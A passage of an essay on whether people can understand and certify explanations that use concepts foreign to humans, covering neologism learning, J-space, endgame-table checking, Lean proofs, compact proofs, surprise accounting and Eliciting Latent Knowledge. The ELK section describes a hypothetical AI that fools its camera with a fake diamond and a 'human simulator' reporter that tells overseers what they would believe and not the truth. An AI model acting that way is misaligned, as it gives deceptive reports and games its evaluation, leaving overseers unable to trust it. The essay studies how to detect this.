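An explanation in ordinary language may also fail because the language has no word for the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models need to develop new words together. Their argument starts from the same division into human knowledge H and machine knowledge M as the AlphaZero study, which Kim co-wrote. Chess players developed words like "fork" and "pin" by playing and talking together, but people have no shared history of this kind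 with a machine.

A familiar word can also mislead people. Researchers found a single activation in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the network has our concept of sentiment, but its concept may only partly overlap with ours. A new word would remind people that they don't yet know what it means.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that new words are useful even if a long description in existing words might express the same concept, because a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat". They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as systems become superhuman, which conflicts with the convergence hypotheses discussed earlier.

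A more serious objection is that a label explains nothing to people who haven't learned to use it. The name c₂₀, from the example with 20 layers of definition, doesn't help someone who doesn't know the layers below it. The paper concedes that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it. It recommends words for concepts just beyond what a learner can manage, and counts a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful. By that standard, most of the work is in teaching people when a word applies rather than in coining it.

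### Teaching a frozen model a word

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for teaching a model new words. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to Gemma-3-4B, a small model, and gave it the embedding of a neutral existing word as a starting point. They then trained only the new word's embedding, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

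The training data came from 700 questions, each used three times. Each question was followed by a request such as "Give me a ~ answer", with the new word in place of the "~". Each example included an answer with the desired property, such as being one sentence long, and an ordinary answer without it. Training adjusted the new word's embedding to make the desired answers more likely. Because nothing else changed, the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent, and the word can only trigger behavior that the frozen network could already produce.

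The researchers then asked Gemma what the word meant, although its training had included no definitions. In one version, they asked for synonyms. In another, they asked 12 questions about what such answers are like, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, summarised Gemma's replies as a single instruction.

To check a definition, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the behaviour returned. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the prompt closes:

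(score with the prompt − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

For instance, ordinary answers averaged 787 words and the short training examples averaged 90. A prompt that brought the average down to 438 words would score about 50%. The scores on 100 new questions were:

| Behaviour | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
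| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words clearly worked, and the long definitions did nearly as well on average. This is good evidence that the definitions captured much of what the model had learned. But Gemma answered the 12 questions with the new word in the prompt, so its replies may have shown the behaviour as well as described it. Gemini could then have worked out the concept from the style of the replies. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", a word Gemma may have used more often in its replies.

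A high score also doesn't guarantee that a definition is right. The training examples for wrong answers came from asking for answers that were factually wrong or otherwise flawed. The definition for wrong answers recommends, among other things, a random word or a random string of characters. It scored 127%, presumably because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. A person who relied on this definition would expect gibberish and might believe a plausible falsehood.

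People could also name all seven behaviours already, since the researchers had created the examples with requests like "Be as concise as possible." In another experiment, they taught Gemma a word for answers that a Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. This is closer to a foreign concept, because a person can't easily tell which of two answers Gemini would rate as more probable. When the prompt used the new word, 67% of Gemma's answers met this criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. An interesting next step would be to ask Gemma to define the word, then test whether the definition helps people pick out the more probable answers.

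### "Give me a lack answer"

When the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms for the word trained to produce one-sentence answers, its response included "lack" and an invented etymology, that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". Oddly, asking Gemma for "a lack answer" still cut the average length of its responses from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closes about 65% of the gap to the training examples. In Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, the same request cut the median length from 37 sentences to 4.

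Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for such words, which reliably cause a behaviour in models but seem unrelated to that behaviour when people read them. In another example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering. The researchers relied on their own judgement of how strange the words were. Some readers might guess that a "lack answer" lacks detail, and a quick survey could show how many would.

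"Record", another of Gemma's synonyms, left the average at 42.8 sentences, so having a strange noun in that position can explain at most part of why the model writes less with "lack". Testing a few hundred arbitrary words would show how unusual "lack" is.

Some of Gemma's other synonyms may reflect the word an embedding started from rather than what the embedding learned in training. The embedding for short answers started at the word "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started at "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these synonyms produced more than 5% of the behaviour.

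The transfer to Gemini shows that the effect of "lack" isn't limited to one set of weights. But Google makes both models, and they may have learned from much of the same text. Repeating the test on models from other companies would show whether the association is common to language models or particular to one family. Even if every model responded to "lack" in the same way, people reading the word would still not know to expect short answers.

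### What a model can put into words

A model can define a concept well only if whatever it uses internally is available to the part of it that produces words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied this in several of Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They measured how small changes to the activations h at one layer affect the final layer, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

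J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Averaging picks out a general tendency to produce a word, rather than an activation's effect in one particular context. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) uses the term J-space for whatever a small number of directions found this way can express together, and compares it to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and control.

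In one experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part inside the J-space, which held only about 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, and a remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with that of another item, the other item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the remainder.

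Some of this difference is built in, because the researchers chose the J-space directions for their effect on what the model says. A better test used facts that the model needs but never states. To work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, for example, the model must first identify the animal as a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%.

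Other abilities seem to bypass the J-space. After the model had read a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another task, the model broke lines at about the right width even though the number of characters per line was missing from its J-space. The number did appear there when the model was asked about it.

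So a model may use information without being ready to report it, and its definitions may leave out whatever it does automatically. A language model that became superhuman at chess could rely on a foreign concept at every move and still explain its moves using only the familiar ideas it could name. The line-width example is more encouraging because the right question brought the missing information into the J-space, but that information was a number, which already has a name.

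The method describes activations only with single entries from the model's vocabulary, so it can't show whether a foreign concept would appear in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues found some word lists that made no sense to them. These could be noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something meaningful that the researchers failed to recognise. A foreign concept might well produce a list of oddly matched words, but a flaw in the method might produce one too.

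### What agreement between models is worth

If an explanation reliably improves another model's predictions, it contains information the model can use. Using more models as judges makes this conclusion more reliable only if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so a unanimous answer is correct about 98% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a unanimous answer is correct only 80% of the time.

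Three of the judge models that Poché and colleagues tested agreed on about 85% of their predictions, but the explanations had little effect on those predictions. Much of the agreement must therefore have come from the models' prior knowledge or assumptions about the task. Judges can also agree because they share an error. For example, a panel of the Go programs that misjudged loops of stones could have unanimously approved an explanation of why a doomed group was safe.

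Scoring judges against measured outcomes, as Karvonen and colleagues did, prevents a shared mistake from counting as a success. In chess, the outcome could be the result of playing on from the position, or the result from a formal checker if there are few enough pieces. An explanation could still pass this test and be wrong about the cause if it leads to the right predictions on the cases tested. This is less likely when those cases are more varied.

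Researchers need a separate test of whether people can use the explanation, but they can keep the same two phases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes experiments with both people and language models as judges. If an explanation helped the models but not the people, it might contain something like "lack", or rely on concepts the people had not learned. Giving the people examples and testing them again would help show which.

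A model can also reject a good explanation. Cao and Yang describe a "verifier gap", which arises when a fixed evaluator can't measure a new concept's value because that value depends on questions nobody can ask without the concept. One of their examples is entropy, whose value became clear through later theories and technologies rather than through a high score on an existing measure. A judge that lacks a foreign concept may, like a person, gain nothing from an explanation that uses it. Before discarding the explanation, researchers could train the judge on examples of the concept, as Schut and colleagues trained their student network, and then repeat the test.

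## What can be certified about an explanation whose concepts no human holds?

Suppose a chess program recommends a queen sacrifice and explains it with a concept foreign to human experts. Anyone who relies on the explanation accepts three separate claims: the reasoning is valid (the conclusion follows from the premises), the explanation is faithful (it describes what the program computed), and the conclusion means what people take it to mean.

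Any of these can fail while the other two hold. A correct proof that the sacrifice wins may have nothing to do with why the program chose it. A faithful account of a Go program that misjudges loops of stones would include the program's mistake. A valid, faithful explanation could conclude that the king is "safe" in a sense that no player would recognise.

Certifying a claim means establishing it to a stated standard. This is sometimes possible without understanding the concepts in the explanation at all.

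### Checking an endgame table

A program builds an endgame table by working backwards from checkmate. For each position, the table gives either the number of moves White still needs to win or "not won". A second program can check the finished table without working backwards again. Using only the rules of chess, it compares each position's entry with the entries for the positions one legal move away.

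| Position | What the checker confirms |
|---|---|
| Black is checkmated | The entry is 0 |
| White to move, entry n | Some move leads to an entry of n − 1, and no move leads to a lower one |
| Black to move, entry n above 0 | Black has a legal move, no move leads to an entry above n or to "not won", and at least one leads to n |
| White to move, "not won" | Every legal move leads to "not won" |
| Black to move, "not won" | Some move leads to "not won", or Black has no legal move but isn't in check |

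If every entry passes, the whole table is right. White can keep lowering the number from any numbered position, and it can only reach zero at checkmate. Black can always stay among the "not won" positions once in one, and none of those is checkmate.

In the earlier position, the white king is on g6, the white queen is on b7, the black king is on h8, and it is Black's move. The only legal move is king to g8, which leads to a position whose entry is 1, so this entry must also be 1. If the table has 2, the checker reports an error. The check doesn't require an explanation of why a queen is strong on the seventh row.

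Checking the checkmate positions is essential, because if every number in a table were one too high, the comparisons between neighbouring positions would all still hold, and only the checkmate entries would expose the error. Real tables have had faults of this kind. Hurd and Haworth's *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations* describes a generator that failed to record certain positions as already lost. Because each table uses results from endings with fewer pieces, the fault spread to seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables and many six-piece tables before a user noticed it.

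They conclude from such cases that a check that stays within one ending can miss errors that come in through captures, so the checker also has to look up the simpler endings. They also conclude that the checker should be independent of the program that generates the tables. Eugene Nalimov, who produced the most widely used tables, ran a separate check on each one, but his checking program shared about 80% of its code with the program that generated them.

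The checker also relies on definitions of "legal move" and "checkmate". Hurd's *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* states the laws of chess, without pawns or castling, in formal logic. A theorem prover, a program that accepts only valid steps of reasoning, then derived all the four-piece tables from these laws. It can prove, for example, that White can force mate from a given position within 15 moves but not within 14. *Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* later applied the same idea with a different prover.

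No prover can establish that the formal laws match the official handbook, because the handbook is in English. People have to compare the two, so Hurd tried to make the definitions easy to read. He had a shorter definition of the knight's move but didn't use it, because readers would have to think for a moment to see that it was correct. He also had to add a condition that all the pieces stand on the board. Without it, the definitions would have described chess on an infinite board, and the prover would have accepted valid proofs about that game.

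Someone can also misread a correct table. Some tables count the moves to checkmate, while others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move. Hurd and Haworth show that an engine that treats the second count as the first may fail to take an undefended piece, because the count restarts after a capture and makes the win look further away.

### When the property itself is foreign

These problems of meaning were fixable because players, programmers and the checker all worked with the same pieces and squares. Suppose instead that we want to certify that a position is "safe", defined as v · z ≥ 5, where z is the position's activations and v is some concept vector. A computer can check this arithmetic almost instantly, but the check doesn't show that the score has anything to do with safety, and neither does calling v the "safety vector".

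In chess, we could still connect v to something players already understand, such as whether a position is lost. We could take positions from a small ending that score at least 5 on v and look up how many are lost. If none were, we would have a certified fact about v that matters to any player, even if nobody understood v.

A foreign concept is much less of a problem in the middle of an argument than in its conclusion. For example, if a position has property c, and every position with property c is won, then the position is won. If c has a formal definition and the endgame is small enough, a computer can check both premises, and people need to understand only what "won" means.

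Now suppose the conclusion is that an AI system's answer is honest, and the only available test of honesty is a pattern in the system's activations. We would have no equivalent of the table to consult. A proof that the pattern is present would be valid, but if we replaced the label "honest" with "c₂₀", nobody would know whether the pattern was desirable. The proof would seem important because of the label, which nobody has checked.

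### Lean and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematics shows the same division of labour on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

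Lean's checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it can certify that the proof is valid whether or not anyone understands it. A proof can introduce any number of new concepts, provided each has a formal definition, and the checker will handle them as easily as familiar ones.

A proof checker such as Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one that people care about. The twin prime conjecture, for instance, is that for every number n there are two primes p and p + 2 with p greater than n. Suppose someone formalising it reverses the inequality and claims that for every n above 3 there are two such primes with p smaller than n. This is trivial, since 3 and 5 always work, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

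People therefore have to read the formal statement and every definition it depends on, which is often far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* looks at a smaller release from August 2026, which OpenAI presented in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. To check the translation into Lean, a reader had to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Readers don't need to understand foreign concepts that appear only in a proof, but if a statement used a new concept built on 20 other new ones, they would need all 20 definitions.

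Faithfulness hardly matters for the proofs, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It does matter for the summaries of the model's reasoning that OpenAI released for ten of the families, and Lean can't check whether they describe what the model did.

Problems appeared within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* cites a report by Retraction Watch that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point, so readers had only the ordinary text for most of them. A complete Lean proof would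 have exposed the sign error, but it might not have revealed a wrong citation or a badly chosen hypothesis.

The release includes claims about famous problems, such as the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. Mint reports that some mathematicians doubt the proofs are clear enough for others to build on. Berliner and Day similarly complained that the queen-against-rook table gave them correct moves but no ideas.

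Lean can't establish that a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found solutions in existing papers. The website listing the problems called them "open" because the mathematician who ran it didn't know of a solution. People took the word to mean that nobody had solved them, so the announcement was wrong even if the mathematics was correct.

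### Proofs about a network

A proof can also help measure how faithful an explanation of a network is. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. For each network M, they looked for a number b and a proof that

average of f(l, M(t)) ≥ b

t is an input, l is the right answer, f is 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and the average is over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. b is therefore a guaranteed accuracy.

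Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the most work, while guaranteeing only 0% accuracy takes no work and is useless. A proof between these extremes has to use an explanation of how the network operates. These networks give more attention to larger numbers, then copy the number that gets the most. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1. If the two largest numbers are 41 and 40 and the others are much smaller, 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets about 23%.

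A proof based on this explanation can deal with large groups of inputs at once, but it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's three main paths separately | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of a number | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
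| The same, with a cruder way of combining errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than trying every input and gives up less than five percentage points.

The last two rows differ only in how the proof adds up worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network contribute to the score of the right answer, 10 and 0 on half the inputs and 0 and 10 on the other half. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the lowest value of each part separately can guarantee only 0, because it allows for both parts contributing 0 at once, which never happens. Moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before taking the lowest values raises the guarantee to 10 in this example. Gross and colleagues used a trick of this kind.

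*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program V(θ, E) that takes a network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a guaranteed bound. Nobody has to read E, so it could consist entirely of foreign concepts. A shorter proof suggests a simpler explanation, and a tighter bound for the same length of proof suggests a more faithful one. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Their proofs that approximate the network's attention by a single pattern gave tighter bounds on networks where the approximation was more accurate.

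A weak bound is harder to interpret. The networks were right 99.9% of the time, even when the best short proof could guarantee only 70%. The explanation may have been mostly correct, with the rest of the gap due to worst cases that never occur. The problem gets worse as more parts interact. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the network's matrices one at a time, each error was small, but the worst possible combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

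The networks in this study have one layer and, by the dimensions given, 8,320 parameters. The 270-million-parameter chess network mentioned earlier is about 32,000 times larger and has many layers, so errors could build up from layer to layer.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that such guarantees will ever be practical for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof has to rule out every hidden pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although anyone who treats the digits as random will estimate a tenth.

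The center proposes using such estimates, which it calls heuristic explanations. They rest on the assumption that there is no further structure until somebody points some out. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can turn out to be wrong when someone finds a new pattern.

To score these explanations, the center adds up two amounts of information, both in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

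The first amount counts the arbitrary choices that the explanation has to specify. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is, given the explanation. If each of N cases has a probability p of coming out as observed under the explanation, this amount is N log₂(1/p).

The center's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs pass through two halves made of AND, OR and NOT gates, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

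| Explanation | To state it | Still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| Each half is the exact opposite of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so 256 × log₂(4/3) bits remain after the first step. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates barely improves the total, but it leads to the full explanation. Wherever one half computes "a and b", the other computes "not a, or not b". One of the two must be true, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

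By the same count, a circuit of this design with two inputs would need 5 bits of explanation for 4 cases, so a plain list would be better. With 16 inputs, 47 bits would account for 65,536 cases. The same rule applied earlier to a new vocabulary, which has to shorten descriptions by more than the length of its definitions. It also suggests a way to decide whether the difficult phase of the two-bishops ending contains a concept. If no explanation has a lower total than a list of the right moves, nothing explains the phase better than the list does.

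The total depends on which patterns are treated as short to state, so the choice of vocabulary still matters. A low total also doesn't mean that a person could use the explanation, since the total doesn't include the work of applying it.

Gabriel Wu, a visitor at the center, wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that picks the largest of four numbers. The explanation's estimates of the network's accuracy were much closer to the truth than the guaranteed bounds. But there is little evidence yet about large networks. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the center's more recent goal as predicting a network's outputs from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random samples does. Meeting that goal would be most useful for rare failures, which random samples tend to miss.

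We can use both measures to evaluate an explanation without a human reader, though somebody still has to specify the behaviour to explain. "Picks the largest number" and "outputs TRUE" are easy to write down. But to prove that a network is honest 95% of the time, we would need a formula that gives 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a dishonest one.

### The translator and the simulator

The system might supply the missing link itself by answering questions about its own knowledge in ordinary words. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it is hard to know whether to believe the answers.

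"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond by operating a vault full of machinery too complicated for the owner to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then chooses actions whose forecast looks good to people. But a plan that leaves a perfect fake on the pedestal looks just as good as one that keeps the diamond safe.

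The predictor couldn't have forecast the footage correctly without somehow representing the swap. So the owner adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that uses the predictor's activations to answer "Is the diamond still there?" The owner trains it on cases where people are sure of the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reads the diamond's location from the activations and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and reports that.

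| What happens | What the camera shows | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief walks off with it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves an obvious fake | A piece of glass | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

People can label only the first three cases reliably, and the two reporters agree on all of them, so more cases of the same kind won't help tell them apart. If people sometimes mislabel cases, training will even favour the simulator, which makes the same mistakes.

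This is a problem of ontology mismatch, even though the question uses only familiar concepts, such as a diamond. The predictor may have no single signal for a diamond. It might instead represent what fills each point in the room, in which case the translator can search those points for a diamond. If the predictor's concepts are many layers away from ours, the translation could be extremely long.

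The length of the human simulator depends only on how people think, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. Choosing the simplest reporter could therefore select the simulator instead of the translator. We would have the same difficulty with an AI judge, because we would have to know whether its verdict came from translation or simulation.

### Teaching the overseer

One response is to use AI systems to help teach people the missing concepts until those people can label the difficult cases correctly. The experiment with grandmasters gives some hope that experts can learn new combinations of familiar ideas.

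Christiano and colleagues object that people may not be able to keep up with the predictor. Training changes a network in whatever way improves its predictions, while science has to go through ideas that people can follow and so may need far more computing to reach the same knowledge. They compare a program that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does, and suggest that the second might take much more computing to train. If people learn only part of what the predictor uses, a reporter that simulates these better-educated people will fit every label they can give but still be wrong about a theft that relies on the part they haven't learned.

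People could also try to replace their own way of describing the world with the predictor's. They would then make good forecasts, but the new description might not contain anything they recognised as a diamond, so they would still have to look for a translation.

### Translating only what the decision needs

Christiano and colleagues use the term "narrow elicitation" for getting a system to answer questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer, such as whether someone is alive or whether a diamond is in its vault. The diamond's owner doesn't need to understand the machinery that guards it. If the full explanation involves concepts that people lack, the reporter (the model that answers the questions) can leave it out.

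This is a much smaller task than learning a whole vocabulary, and it seems right that most decisions depend on a few ordinary facts. But even for one question, both kinds of reporter can fit the labels, so something else has to favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider several options, such as penalising reporters that need a lot of computing, on the theory that looking up a fact is quicker than simulating a person. This might work, but if the predictor is big enough, looking up the fact could take longer.

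They could also compare answers. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the camera catches the thief's sleeve in only one. A human simulator would report only that theft, and the mismatch might expose the simulator. Christiano and colleagues reply that a simulator could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people apply, although they admit that this argument is far from conclusive. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's activations. A simulator could earn this reward by using the activations as random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

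Narrow elicitation also sets aside questions without a clear answer. "Is this advice honest?" is often one of them, because advice can be true in every detail and still mislead.

A more indirect approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, avoids translation. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* connects it to heuristic explanations. Normally, the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. If an explanation accounts for all the trusted footage but not for the footage forecast for a new plan, something unusual is producing the picture, and the owner can reject the plan without knowing the cause. The owner would also reject plans that are unusual but harmless, and researchers don't yet know how to find such explanations for large networks.

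### Relying on outcomes

The owner could also judge the system by its results and ignore its knowledge. This works very well in chess because the rules define the result, everyone can see it on the board, and the players can play again after a loss.

In the vault, people see the result through a camera that the plan may have compromised. Extra sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour them, but they consider it dangerous to rely on adding ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Waiting longer helps only if someone eventually discovers the fraud, and by then the diamond is gone. A fake that nobody ever discovered would be recorded as a success, and a system trained on those records would learn to produce more fakes.

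Chess could still show which kind of reporter training tends to produce. Players long believed that two bishops could not generally beat a knight, until Thompson's endgame table showed that they could. Researchers could train a reporter on a strong network's activations, using only positions that players judge correctly, and then ask it about positions that the network correctly evaluates as won for White but players consider drawn. A translator would answer that White wins, a human simulator would answer that the game is drawn, and the table would show which answer is correct. Finding a translator would be encouraging, but the result might not extend to concepts such as "honest", which lack the formal definition that the rules of chess give "won".
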